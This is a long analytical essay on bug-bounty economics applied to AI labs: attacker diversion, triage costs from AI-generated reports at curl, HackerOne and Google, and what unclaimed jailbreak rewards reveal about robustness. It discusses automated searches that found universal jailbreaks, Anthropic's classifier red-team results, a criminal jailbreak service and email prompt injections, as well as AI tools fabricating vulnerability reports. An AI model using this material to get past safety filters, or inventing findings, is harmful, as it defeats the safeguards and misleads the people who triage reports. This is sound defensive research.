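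One of the paper's example markets has two committed attackers, who would each gain 210,000 from misusing the flaw, and 20 persuadable hackers, who would each gain 150,000. An attack costs the firm 210,000, and the firm and the hackers are equally good at searching. With a bounty of 150,000 and no other participants, solving the model's equations gives the following chances of finding the flaw first.

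| Who finds the flaw first | No bounty | Bounty of 150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A committed attacker, who misuses it | 58.1% | 58.4% |
| A persuadable hacker, who misuses it | 12.9% | 0% |
| A persuadable hacker, who reports it | 0% | 17.4% |
| The firm | 29.0% | 24.2% |

In the example, the bounty lowers the chance of an attack from 71% to 58%, entirely because some would-be attackers switch to reporting. The committed attackers do slightly better than before, since the firm faces less risk from outsiders and cuts its own searching by about 17%. If 30 people who would never attack also join, the committed attackers' chance falls to 57.7%. Switching has such a large effect because the example assumes 20 hackers whom the bounty is just large enough to persuade, and a bounty would bring little benefit in a market without them.

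Zhou and Hui prove that in their model a worthwhile bounty always makes an attack less likely, even when it leads committed attackers to search harder. But extra participants can still leave the firm worse off, because it may pay someone who posed no threat the full reward for a flaw that its own staff would have found. If its staff are good enough and there are enough such participants, the firm does best to offer no reward.

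A large crowd can also keep the reward too low to attract more dangerous hackers. The firm might be willing to pay one of them $100,000, but it would have to offer everyone the same amount. Zhou and Hui suggest paying different people different amounts, and point out that Apple pays at most half its maximum for a report without a working exploit. They also mention that Uber once paid $100,000 to a hacker who was extorting it, ten times the highest reward it advertised. That payment is a poor example of diversion, because paying extortionists gives other people a reason to try extortion, but it does show what a firm may be willing to pay under threat.

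Legal protection can backfire in a similar way. A safe harbour is meant to encourage honest testing, but a firm that sees a stranger probing its systems may be unable to tell a tester from an attacker. If the safe harbour also makes searching less risky for attackers, it can reduce the firm's payoff, unless the firm is much worse than outsiders at finding flaws. Zhou and Hui recommend making testers easier to identify. Amazon, for example, requires participants to create accounts and include the account information in their test traffic.

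Anthropic's biology bounty does something similar by giving accepted researchers a separate copy of the model, so the company can promise not to take legal action against them without also protecting strangers who attack the public version. The result is therefore a reason to design legal protection carefully, but it does not refute premise 11, that legal risk stops people from testing or reporting.

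### Looking for people who switched

Neither model provides evidence that a real attacker has switched to reporting. Zhou and Hui do give figures on large data breaches, those with at least 30,000 stolen records. Firms with bounties had nine in 2019 and eight during the COVID-19 outbreak, while other firms went from 71 to 97. If breaches had grown at the same rate in both groups, the firms with bounties would have had about 12. A difference of four could easily be chance, and firms that run bounties probably have better security for other reasons.

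People in the industry have long said that would-be attackers switch to reporting flaws. The Register's *Forget black hats* describes a RAND Corporation report suggesting that legal markets for flaws tempt skilled hackers away from crime. An executive at Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, told the outlet that hackers move to the legal market once it becomes more attractive. This account of incentives is plausible, but it doesn't include a figure for how many people moved.

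Jobert Abma of HackerOne made a more modest claim in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca. Abma said the company had never set out to compete with the black market. Abma's case for bounties was that anyone who finds a flaw and keeps it secret risks somebody else reporting it. This is an argument about racing, but the risk might also cause some switching, because a finder who expects somebody else to report the flaw soon has more reason to take the reward now.

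The platforms have also surveyed their members. Route Fifty's *What drives white-hat hackers?* (2020) reports a Bugcrowd survey of nearly 3,500 researchers, who valued flexible hours and improving their skills more than money. People like this do not seem to be choosing between a bounty and a crime. In a HackerOne survey of 1,698 hackers, summarised by CircleID (2018), money was a top motive, and nearly one in four had left a flaw unreported because the company had no way to receive it. Staying silent is different from attacking, but an attacker could still have found the same flaw. A bounty programme would have given these hackers a way to report it first.

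Both surveys reached only people already on the platforms, and any former criminals among them had an obvious reason not to admit their past. Zhou and Hui point out that studies of how hackers respond to incentives mostly treat them as offenders, even though many researchers recognise that some are neither wholly criminal nor wholly honest. A study that starts with convicted hackers will miss those who switched to reporting flaws before anyone caught them. Google's records show that higher rewards attracted a few productive newcomers, but not what those people had been doing before.

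Movement from reporting to attacking is no better documented. The case of Peter Williams, who sold a defence contractor's exploits to a Russian broker, shows that someone with a legal job in security can also supply the illicit market. But Williams stole those exploits from an employer, so his case is not evidence about whether bounties train attackers. Many of the bug hunters whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed learned from other people's published reports. Attackers can read the same reports, but nobody knows how much this helps them.

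### What exploitation records show

If bounties were turning many attackers into reporters, attackers should get to fewer flaws before reporters do. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) provides the closest thing to a public measure. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a security firm that records which flaws attackers have used. VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its record in the first half of 2026. It had evidence that 23.4% of them, or about 116, were attacked on or before the day they became public. The share in 2025 was 28.9%.

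This looks like a small improvement, but attackers switching to reporting is only one possible cause. The share would also fall if attackers made more use of flaws that were already public. The mix of targets has changed too, with a third of the new entries in software for managing websites, more than in the past. And the record leaves out any flaw that attackers use but nobody detects.

Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. Across all software, newly exploited flaws equaled 1.4% of newly published ones, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. The ratio fell mostly because the number of published flaws grew, rising 45% in six months while exploited ones rose 10%.

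The two rates are hard to compare because they are calculated differently. The 1.3% is the share of a particular group of flaws that were attacked, whereas the 1.4% is the number of attacks on flaws of any age divided by the number of new flaws. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate for AI-found flaws could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 2.2%. Garrity warns that evidence of an attack often appears long after a flaw is published. Several of the main AI bug-hunting programmes had hardly begun, with Anthropic's starting in April and Microsoft's and OpenAI's in May, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026).

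Even a reliable low rate would not be evidence that would-be attackers had switched to reporting. The 1,061 flaws were all disclosed, so they exclude any that a criminal found with AI and kept secret. One would also expect few attacks on disclosed flaws if defenders had found and fixed them first. Many of those defenders are not bounty hunters. The Next Web notes, for example, that Google itself found most of the flaws it fixed in a recent Chrome update.

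A lab could test more directly whether a bounty turns attackers into reporters. It could invite a random half of the users it bans for jailbreaking to apply to its bounty, then compare how often the invited and uninvited users break the rules again. The lab would undercount repeat offenders because some would return under new names, but it would at least be starting with people who had misused a model.

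### Why jailbreaks weaken the race

The race model applies only if both sides look for the same flaw. Oyama and colleagues doubt this, noting that RAND partly attributes its low rediscovery rates to the two sides using different techniques and looking for different flaws. Atefi and colleagues likewise found differences between the browser flaws that attackers used and those that outsiders reported.

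In RAND's data, the overlap rises from under 1% after ninety days to about 40% after fourteen years, so racing attackers to find flaws could prevent many attacks on software that stays in use for a decade. AI models change much faster. OpenAI's biology bounty covered GPT-5.5 for about three months, and at RAND's rate, reporters and attackers would find almost none of the same flaws in that time. Jailbreaks may be easier to rediscover than the exploits RAND studied, but there is also much less time to rediscover them.

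The model also requires a flaw to be closed once somebody has found it. If there is only one flaw, a reporter who finds it first shuts attackers out, but if there are many jailbreaks, an attacker who loses the race to one can look for another. Racing attackers therefore works only if the lab learns enough from each report to block many other jailbreaks.

An attack does not always lead an AI vendor to notice and repair a jailbreak either, as the survival of the criminal chatbot service Kriminal shows. The race model assumes that it does. Many attackers can also skip the race by paying for a service like Kriminal or downloading an unrestricted model.

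The benefit of turning an attacker into a reporter depends less on how many flaws remain, because it removes an attacker instead of a flaw. If someone about to open a jailbreaking service takes a bounty and gives up the plan, the public may benefit even if many other jailbreaks still work. The benefit disappears if another seller serves those customers instead.

### Who would have to switch

Often one person finds a jailbreak and another uses it to do harm. A fraudster may rent access to a jailbroken model without knowing how the jailbreak works. That fraudster could not switch to reporting, because a lab would not pay to hear that the rental service exists, and finding a universal jailbreak takes far more skill than renting access.

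Others steal their access. VulnCheck saw attackers break into computers running LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, and collect login credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude. Garrity counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026. These flaws were in the software around the models, so people who exploit them may be able to earn ordinary security bounties, but they have not shown that they can jailbreak a model.

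At the other extreme, someone determined to build a biological weapon might have the skill to find a jailbreak but no interest in the reward. In Zhou and Hui's terms, this person is a committed attacker at any price a lab could pay. A bounty can stop them only if somebody else reports the jailbreak first and the lab's fix also blocks alternative jailbreaks.

That leaves skilled people who supply jailbreaks to others. Those who sell them are the persuadable hackers in the model. A universal jailbreak seems to earn its seller little, so $50,000 should be enough to win over many of them. But OpenAI and Anthropic vet applicants, and someone known for selling jailbreaks to criminals is unlikely to pass. The people they admit were mostly harmless already, so the labs cannot expect much attack diversion. The vetting may still be right, since the labs give participants dangerous questions to work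 on. Anthropic's public form accepts reports from anyone but promises no money.

A larger group shares jailbreaks for free, like the people Inie and colleagues interviewed. These people resemble bounty hunters much more than criminals, but they may still help criminals by accident, since anyone can copy a method posted online. If a bounty persuades one of them to report a jailbreak privately, criminals lose a free source even though no attacker has become a reporter. The NDA does some good here, provided it does not deter the person from applying.

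Prompt injections fit both models better, because a thief and a reporter may look for the same weakness in the same email assistant. Reporters can get the weakness fixed before a thief exploits it if it is a dangerous action that the developer can block, but they can hardly do so if it is one of countless possible wordings.

A persuadable hacker can also claim a reward for a prompt injection without joining a closed programme, but OpenAI's top reward is less than access to a single email account has sold for. A hobbyist who has found an injection and knows no criminals will probably report it, but a hacking contractor with a list of targets has little reason to.

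## What automated searching does to the cost of a bounty programme

Someone at the firm has to check every report, whoever sends it. AI models have made it much cheaper to search for flaws and write reports, but people still do much of the checking. Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), a talk by the founder of the data-transfer tool curl, quotes an example from the security firm Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about 9 cents per finding. At half an hour of an engineer's time per finding, checking them cost $128,000, or about $36 each.

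In a bounty programme, the searcher pays the 9 cents and the firm pays the $36. With a $500 reward, a searcher who submits all 3,560 findings makes a profit even if only one is valid. This imbalance strengthens premise 7, that the effort spent handling reports would improve safety more if it were spent elsewhere.

### More finders, more duplicates

Valid reports also become less useful as their number grows. Suppose a product has 100 flaws, all equally easy to find, and outsiders make 50 discoveries at random before the firm fixes anything. They will find about 40 different flaws and send in about 10 duplicates. If they make 100 discoveries instead, they will find about 63 different flaws, or 60% more, and send in about 37 duplicates, or three and a half times as many. If only the first report of each flaw earns $1,000, the average valid report earns about $790 in the first case and $630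 in the second.

Something like this happened during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the supply of bug hunting grew. Oyama and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zrahia, Gandal, Markovich and Riordan, *The simple economics of an external shock to a bug bounty platform*, which found that duplicates of valid reports rose disproportionately. Bug hunters could therefore expect to earn less for the same valid work.

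That study's data end in 2021, before bug hunters had today's AI tools. These tools probably make duplicates more common because people who run the same model on the same code will often get the same results. Stenberg has seen duplicate reports that match in far more detail than reports from two people working separately would.

Yet software may still contain a great many flaws. In *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, Aggarwal and Singh of HackerOne cite Firefox, which has a long history of security reviews and bounties. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still produced 112 bug reports for the browser in two weeks, and Mozilla confirmed 22 of them as vulnerabilities. Aggarwal and Singh conclude that flaws were always plentiful and people lacked the means to find them. Duplicate reports can still be frequent. If a product has 10,000 flaws but the popular tools easily find only the same 100,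 researchers will submit duplicates as often as if there were only 100.

### What happened to bounties in 2025 and 2026

curl opened its bounty in April 2019. By the time it closed, researchers had earned over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, and Stenberg considered it a success. The trouble came in 2025, when many people submitted flaws that AI models had made up. One report described a crash that never happened in a function that did not exist.

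Stenberg asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but according to LWN they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, in the hope that fewer people would send in rubbish.

| Period | Reward | Number of reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
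| Before 2025 | Yes | Less than half the 2025 rate | Over 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | More than double earlier years | Under 5% |
| March and April 2026 | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

Reports fell off for a few weeks, but in March they returned in greater numbers than ever, and most were now good. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the recovered share as 15–16%. Removing the reward may have discouraged some of the worst reporters, but it can't explain why volume doubled, and better AI models are the more likely reason for the rise in quality.

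The recovery reduced the work of finding each flaw but increased the total work of running the programme. In 2025, curl confirmed fewer than five vulnerabilities for every 100 reports, so its team read more than 20 reports to find one. With twice as many reports and a 15% confirmation rate, it would confirm 30 out of 200, or one in about seven. Each report takes hours or days to assess, and Stenberg says the better ones take longer.

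By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day. Stenberg reported in his weekly update of 24 October 2026 that the rate had briefly reached about ten a day. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that curl would handle low- and medium-severity flaws in public from 26 October so that more people could help. Over 90% of recent submissions had fallen below high severity. Stenberg accepted that the change would give attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws handled in public.

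Other programmes had similar trouble. HackerOne's *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* reports that the platform received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year before. The valid share held steady at about 25%, so the number of valid reports for the month rose from about 6,700 to roughly 11,700. Firms fixed only about 19% more flaws than a year earlier, so backlogs grew. HackerOne (2026) repeated the growth figures in April when it launched a product for validating reports, so it had a commercial reason to stress them.

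In the spring, the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid curl's rewards for years, suspended its own programme. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* relays HackerOne's explanation that researchers were finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them. Node.js, a widely used system for running web applications, lost its bounty funding and stopped paying rewards, though it still accepted reports.

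GitHub, which hosts software projects, kept paying but became more selective. In May, it asked newer researchers to include a working demonstration and changed how it rewards low-risk findings (GitHub, *Raising the bar*). In July, it split its bounty into public and private programmes (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

Google went further on 1 October, when it stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty, which had paid between $100 and $31,337. According to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, Google blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". The programme still accepts supply-chain reports, and Google plans an update in early 2027 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability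 Reports*).

Google's complaint is surprising because, later the same month, *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that invented reports had practically disappeared from curl since the spring. One difference is that Google was still paying, so a person with thousands of doubtful findings had a reason to submit them. But rewards do not always have this effect. The share of valid reports held steady on HackerOne, where many programmes pay, and in 2025 other paying open-source projects, such as Ruby and Rails, did not see the surge that curl did. Firms also disagree about what counts as valid.

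A firm cannot solve the problem by rejecting every report that involved AI. Stenberg says that all of the hundreds of reports curl had recently received involved it. Wordfence, which runs a bounty for flaws in WordPress software, reports in *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) that the share of submissions with declared AI use rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% by April. The true share may be higher, since people reporting flaws to curl quickly stopped admitting that they had used AI.

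### When rules against spam help

Bounty platforms have responded with rules that make it harder to submit junk. Oyama and colleagues list several. Immunefi allows new researchers one report a day until one of their reports earns a reward. Cantina takes a deposit with each submission and keeps it if the report is spam. Bugcrowd announced permanent bans for mass submission after its queue grew by 334% in three weeks. All these rules burden people who report flaws but not attackers, who have no need to submit reports.

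Oyama's team adds two costs to the race model of reporters and attackers. The first is a participation cost, such as the effort of preparing a demonstration, which each expert must bear. Experts join until the last one only just covers this cost. The second is the vendor's triage burden, *β*, for each unit of effort that experts spend searching. The vendor's total cost is

expected damage from attacks + expected rewards + *β* × experts' total search effort

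In the base case, stricter rules cut the number of experts from 25.8 to 8.8. The remaining experts face less competition and each search about 17% harder, but their total effort still falls from 9.25 units to 3.68. Attackers therefore find more flaws first. The extra damage exceeds the saving on rewards by 1.18, while the triage cost falls by 5.57 × *β*. The rules reduce the total cost only if *β* is above 1.18 / 5.57, or about 0.211.

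| Triage burden (*β*) | Vendor's cost, looser rules | Vendor's cost, stricter rules | Effect of stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | Loses 1.18 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 | Loses 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 | Gains 1.05 |
| 0.8 | 20.50 | 17.22 | Gains 3.28 |

These numbers are illustrative and are not in dollars, and a vendor can't find its own *β* in its accounts. A platform might also miss the harm, because each remaining expert's chance of finding a given flaw first rises from 1.7% to 2.3% even as the group as a whole finds less.

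The threshold of 0.211 applies only if the vendor keeps its reward fixed. In the base case, a vendor that can adjust its reward never gains from stricter rules, because it can discourage reporters just as well by paying less. With a triage burden of 0.2, it raises its reward from 17.3 to 19.7 under the stricter rules but still ends up with 6 experts instead of 15, and its total cost rises from 14.56 to 14.99. Whether or not the reward is fixed, stricter rules reduce both the experts' coverage and the triage bill, and they hurt vendors with a low triage burden.

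Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that Google cut some rewards for Android and Chrome flaws in 2026 while expecting its total payouts to rise. But a vendor can cut rewards only until they reach zero. Stricter rules can still help a vendor that attracts too many reporters even with no reward, which the model treats as an exception. curl has been in roughly that position since March.

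The model also assumes that every report comes from an expert who is really searching. It therefore leaves out the worthless reports that the rules are meant to stop, and probably understates what the rules achieve. Oyama and colleagues accept this and say that a filter which removed only worthless reports would be better than any barrier to taking part. Such a filter is hard to build. When the security firm GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, for example, triagers closed the reports without payment because they wanted proof that would have required an actual attack.

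A vendor can sometimes tell that a rule has helped without knowing anything about attackers. The rule was worthwhile if it saved more than the number of valid severe reports lost multiplied by the damage from one attack. For example, suppose a rule saves a lab $200,000 a year but loses it two valid severe reports. If one attack would do $50,000 of damage, the rule helped, because two attacks would do $100,000. If one attack would do $10 million, the lab can't tell whether the rule helped, since attackers might never have found those two flaws.

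The labs' closed biology bounties are an extreme version of these rules, because nobody can submit anything without passing a review. In the model, strict rules do the most harm to the vendors with the most to lose from an attack, and few attacks would be worse than one with a biological weapon. However, vetting keeps dangerous questions and answers away from strangers, a benefit that the model does not include.

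### Checking a report about a model

Jailbreak hunters can automate their searches too. Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations and found that 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. If SpaceXAI paid $25,000 for each universal jailbreak, someone with a similar program could claim nearly $1.6 million from a single batch. The company could refuse to pay twice for the same weakness, but its staff would have to work out which of the 63 jailbreaks shared a weakness. Automation therefore strengthens Google's objection to jailbreak bounties.

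Against a well-defended model, most of the batch would be invalid. Suppose a researcher makes 10,000 attempts, of which 10 succeed, and uses an automatic grader as accurate as Timm's, which missed 24% of successes and passed 2% of failures. The grader would flag about eight real successes and 200 failures. If the researcher submitted them all, fewer than 4% would be valid, about the same rate as in curl's worst year. A careful researcher would rerun the flagged prompts before submitting any, but others could leave that to the lab.

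Labs have one advantage over curl, because people attack hosted models on the labs' own computers. If a report includes a conversation that never took place, the lab can check its logs and reject the report quickly.

The harder task is to judge whether a real answer is dangerous. An engineer can confirm that a software exploit works by running it, but a page of laboratory instructions can look convincing and still be wrong. Suppose a biologist costs $150 an hour and needs 20 minutes to grade each answer. A report of success on OpenAI's five questions would cost $250 to grade, so 200 such reports would cost $50,000, as much as the top reward. Asking for proof does not help much, because the biologist would still have to read the answers submitted as proof.

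A jailbreak that works only some of the time costs more to check. If it works on one attempt in ten, the lab needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. Having the biologist read all 29 responses would take almost ten hours and cost about $1,450. Software can first discard the obvious refusals, though it may also discard some of the successes. A jailbreak that works half the time needs only five attempts for a 97% chance, so a minimum success rate, like the one OpenAI sets for prompt injections, saves a lab a lot of checking.

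Prompt injections are much cheaper to check. A lab can set up a test mailbox, run the attack 100 times and have a program count how often the agent forwards a private file. Google seems to base its bounty rules on what an attack causes the AI to do. SecurityWeek lists prompt injections as outside the scope of Google's AI bounty, yet Google pays for a calendar invitation that makes someone's assistant take an unwanted action. Judging attacks by their effects also lets staff group many differently worded prompts under one harmful action.

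Checking reports cheaply will matter more if their number keeps growing. HackerOne says that valid prompt injection reports on its platform rose by 540% in 2025. The number of programmes covering AI rose by 270% over the same period, so valid prompt injection reports per AI programme grew by about 70%.

AI labs can't use some of the remedies open to software projects. curl can invite the public to help assess minor flaws, but a lab can't ask the public to assess instructions for a weapon. Google has encouraged researchers to submit security improvements to its open-source code instead of reports, but outsiders can't repair a hosted model.

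### Paying for what a lab could find itself

On 5 November 2026, curl received 45 reports in a single email from a free scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) says his team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg thinks other people with AI tools would probably have reported the same problems if curl had not joined the service.

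An AI lab is in a similar position when an outsider reports a jailbreak that its own automated tests would soon have found. Paying for the report only gets the lab the information sooner. Suppose attackers have a 20% chance per year of finding the jailbreak and doing $1 million of harm with it. The report prevents about $5,500 of expected harm if the lab's own tests would have found the jailbreak in ten days, and about $200,000 if they would not have found it within a year.

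But a lab should not assume that one automated search will find everything. Anthropic's Mythos model found only one low-severity problem in its first scan of curl. By late May, with half a release cycle still to go, curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities to announce. Some may have been in new code, but people also use different tools and try different ideas.

A lab could therefore run its own search first and save its large rewards for whatever that search missed. Outsiders would need some assurance that the lab was not falsely claiming to have already found what they reported. The lab could publish a cryptographic hash of each finding as soon as it had one, as Miller did with his Linux exploit. If it later rejected a report as already known, it could show the researcher its finding, under an NDA if necessary, and the hash would prove that the finding came first.

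The lab could also check whether its own search is running out of flaws to find. Aggarwal and Singh describe a method that compares two searches of equal effort, where the first search's findings are removed before the second begins. If the first finds 80 flaws and the second finds 60, the estimated original total is 80² / (80 − 60), or 320. If the second finds 79, the estimate rises to 6,400. The estimate covers only flaws that the lab's tools can find. While it remains high, the lab may get more for its money by running its tools again than by paying outsiders who use similar ones. Once repeated searches find almost nothing, a valid report from an outsider probably reveals a flaw that the lab's tools cannot find.

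## Whether a payout shows how robust a model is

A lab may search its own model thoroughly, offer a large reward, and still receive no valid reports. It would then like to say that the model is hard to break. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) worked out what must be true for an unclaimed reward to support that claim. This is the theory behind premise 4, that a firm can learn how well its safeguards hold from the record of attempts and payouts.

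### Putting a price on security

Schechter started from the premise that buyers could not tell secure software from insecure software, so vendors gained little by improving it. Schechter proposed measuring security by the cost to break, the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find and exploit a flaw. Cryptographers already used such a measure, and the security company RSA offered up to $200,000 to anyone who broke the keys its system relied on. A system that costs at least $1,000 to break can safely protect $100 from a thief, provided the thief can't use the same break ten times. That condition matters for jailbreaks because a universal jailbreak can be reused until the lab blocks it.

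Rewards can set upper and lower bounds on the cost to break a system. If a firm pays $5,000 for a working exploit, a criminal could presumably have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break is at most $5,000. To get a lower bound, the firm offers a reward for every new flaw and repairs each one until the reports stop. Schechter assumed that anyone who believed they could find a flaw for less than the reward would try. On that assumption, once the reports stop, the cost to break is at least as much as the reward.

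Schechter (2002), in *How to Buy Better Testing*, treated the market price of a flaw as a measure of a product's quality. To find that price, he suggested that a firm start with a low reward and raise it until somebody reports a flaw. A firm that offered a large reward from the start would overpay for easy flaws. A tester who has already found a flaw would like to wait for more money, but someone else may report it first.

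Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, pointed out that this is an auction with one buyer and many sellers, in which the price rises until the first seller accepts. Unlike in most auctions, the sellers have nothing to sell until they have put work into a search that may find nothing. They also have to spend time learning how the product works, though only once. Ozment therefore recommended opening with a high reward and committing to keep the auction going for a minimum period, so that enough testers would think it worth starting.

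Ozment also saw that the rising reward works only if testers fear being overtaken. If two people rarely find the same flaw, a tester can safely withhold it while the reward grows. When OpenAI doubled its biology reward in July 2026, the higher amount also applied to GPT-5.5, which researchers had been testing since the spring. Anyone withholding a universal jailbreak for that model stood to gain an extra $25,000. There is no sign that anyone did this, but the reward would have gone unclaimed whether testers had found no jailbreak or were withholding one.

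### When nobody tries

A researcher who cares only about money will make an attempt if

believed chance of success × chance of being first and accepted × reward > cost of the attempt

If a lab offers a $25,000 reward, a researcher might expect to spend $2,000 in time and computing on an attempt to earn it. The researcher believes the attempt has a 5% chance of success, and that a successful report has a 70% chance of being both first and accepted by the lab. The expected payout is 0.05 × 0.7 × $25,000, or $875. This is less than the attempt costs, so a researcher motivated only by the reward would not try.

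If the true chance of success is 50%, an attacker needs two attempts on average, so the cost to break is only $4,000. The $25,000 reward still goes unclaimed because researchers believe the chance is much lower than it is. The table changes one figure at a time.

| Change | Value of an attempt | Does anyone try? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $875 | No |
| The lab doubles the reward to $50,000 | $1,750 | No |
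| A successful report is certain to be first and accepted | $1,250 | No |
| Researchers believe their chance is 12% | $2,100 | Yes |
| Researchers know their true chance is 50% | $8,750 | Yes |

In this example, no one would try until the reward exceeded about $57,000, but a modest correction to researchers' beliefs would be enough to get someone to try even if the reward stayed the same.

The same condition shows how much an unclaimed reward can prove. If nobody thinks an attempt is worthwhile, the cost to break must be greater than

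reward × chance of being first and accepted × (believed chance of success / true chance of success)

If researchers judge their chances of success correctly, the last term is 1 and the bound is $17,500. The bound falls to $1,750 if they think their chance is 5% when it is actually 50%. A lab can estimate how often it accepts reports, but it doesn't know the true chance of success, which it hoped to learn from the bounty.

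Failed attempts are much better evidence of robustness than an unclaimed reward. Suppose 20 researchers each make an independent $2,000 attempt and all fail. The lab can then be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below about 14%, so the cost to break the model with attempts of this kind is at least about $14,000. This calculation doesn't use the size of the reward, though the reward may be why 20 people tried.

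Publicity can make researchers even more pessimistic about their chances. When a lab announces that nobody has broken its model, researchers have reason to think they are less likely to succeed, and fewer of them will try. The reward is then more likely to stay unclaimed, which seems to confirm the announcement.

### Other reasons a reward goes unclaimed

Schechter's lower bound depends on anyone being able to claim the reward, even anonymously. A person who buys a flaw on the black market for less than the reward can profit by reporting it, so no flaw should remain on sale for long below that price. OpenAI and Anthropic prevent this trade by requiring applicants to identify themselves and pass a review. An unclaimed biology reward is therefore some evidence about the people the labs admitted, but very little about anyone else.

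The NDAs turn away an unknown number of skilled people and make the record hard for outsiders to interpret. If a lab pays for a universal jailbreak and doesn't announce it, the winner can't announce it either, so the public can't tell whether anyone has won.

Labs also decide which reports count. Under OpenAI's rules, getting four answers out of five did not entitle someone to the main reward, although an attacker might need only one of those four. Strict grading also discourages attempts. In the example above, a researcher who expected a 35% chance, instead of 70%, of being first and having the report accepted would value the attempt at about $440.

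Ozment noted that a vendor advertising $20,000 worth of security must be ready to pay $20,000 for every flaw that anyone reports, which can be expensive after a release, when customers start using the product in ways the vendor never tested. A lab can limit the bill by paying only the first winner, as OpenAI did in its 2025 rounds. But once someone has won, nobody else has a financial reason to look for a second jailbreak. A vendor could also cheat by calling a new flaw a duplicate, or by having an accomplice report a planted flaw to bring a rising reward back down. Ozment proposed that a trusted third party judge reports and hold the prize money in escrow.

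A finder may also have a better offer from someone else, in which case the reward goes unclaimed even though the flaw is known.

A payout can also understate how robust a model is. If 100 people each spend $2,000 trying to find a jailbreak and one of them wins $25,000, finding it took $200,000 of effort. The lab paid only $25,000 because the other 99 people earned nothing. An attacker working alone could not count on succeeding with a single $2,000 attempt.

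### What Anthropic's challenges found

Anthropic has published more of this record than any other lab. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's first bounty on its filters. 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. About 183 took an active part, which the company defined as sending at least 15 queries and being blocked at least three times. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a report.

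Participants submitted 113 reports. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, although nine reports got more than six. Anthropic still paid out $95,000 because it rewarded partial success. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs and a survey that participants spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which makes the payout about $20 an hour. The team thinks participants may have exaggerated their hours in the survey, in which case they earned more per hour.

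These results are weak evidence about a product that people could use, since the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. They also depended heavily on grading. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the scoring system, for example with very long answers that picked up points. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a software error that let through a short stretch of text after the filter had raised an alarm. Anthropic did not count it as a failure of the filters, though it would have been just as useful to an attacker.

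Anthropic's later public challenge used a different version of the filters. Four people won by getting all eight answers, which took each of them about 50 hours.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report the next rounds in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which tested four designs with eight questions. They call a flaw high-risk if it gets more than five answers with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The last column counts the jailbreaks that got all eight.

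| Design | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for inputs and outputs | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4, taking 27 hours on average |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1, taking 100 hours |
| A cheap filter backed by a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| The version meant for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

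The last design refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so it avoids the main weakness of the first bounty. It also has the lowest rate of high-risk flaws, but that rate is based on a single flaw. If the last design were no better than the oldest, about 3.7 flaws would be expected in 198,000 attempts, and there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were no better than the third design, about one flaw would be expected. The evidence that the filters improved from first to last is fairly good, but the evidence that the last design improved on the third is weak.

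The rounds also differed in ways that could affect the results. Before testing the last two designs, Anthropic raised the top reward from $25,000 to $35,000, shifted money towards the most universal attacks, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with their scoring guides. These changes should have helped bounty hunters, so they probably do not explain the fall in the rate. Attempts are also an imperfect unit because some participants seemed to be using the free access for other work, so Cunningham and colleagues left out people whose requests the filters rarely refused.

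Hours are more useful than attempts for estimating the cost to break. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last design without finding a universal jailbreak. If people like them find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, Anthropic can be 95% confident that finding one takes at least 580 hours on average. At $100 an hour, that would cost at least $58,000, well above the $35,000 reward.

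This estimate includes everyone's hours. The person who found the one high-risk flaw reported spending 30 hours, but the whole group spent 1,736 hours to get that one result. Published discovery times usually leave out the people who failed, which makes a system look much easier to break than it was. But an average over all participants doesn't show how quickly the best of them could find a flaw.

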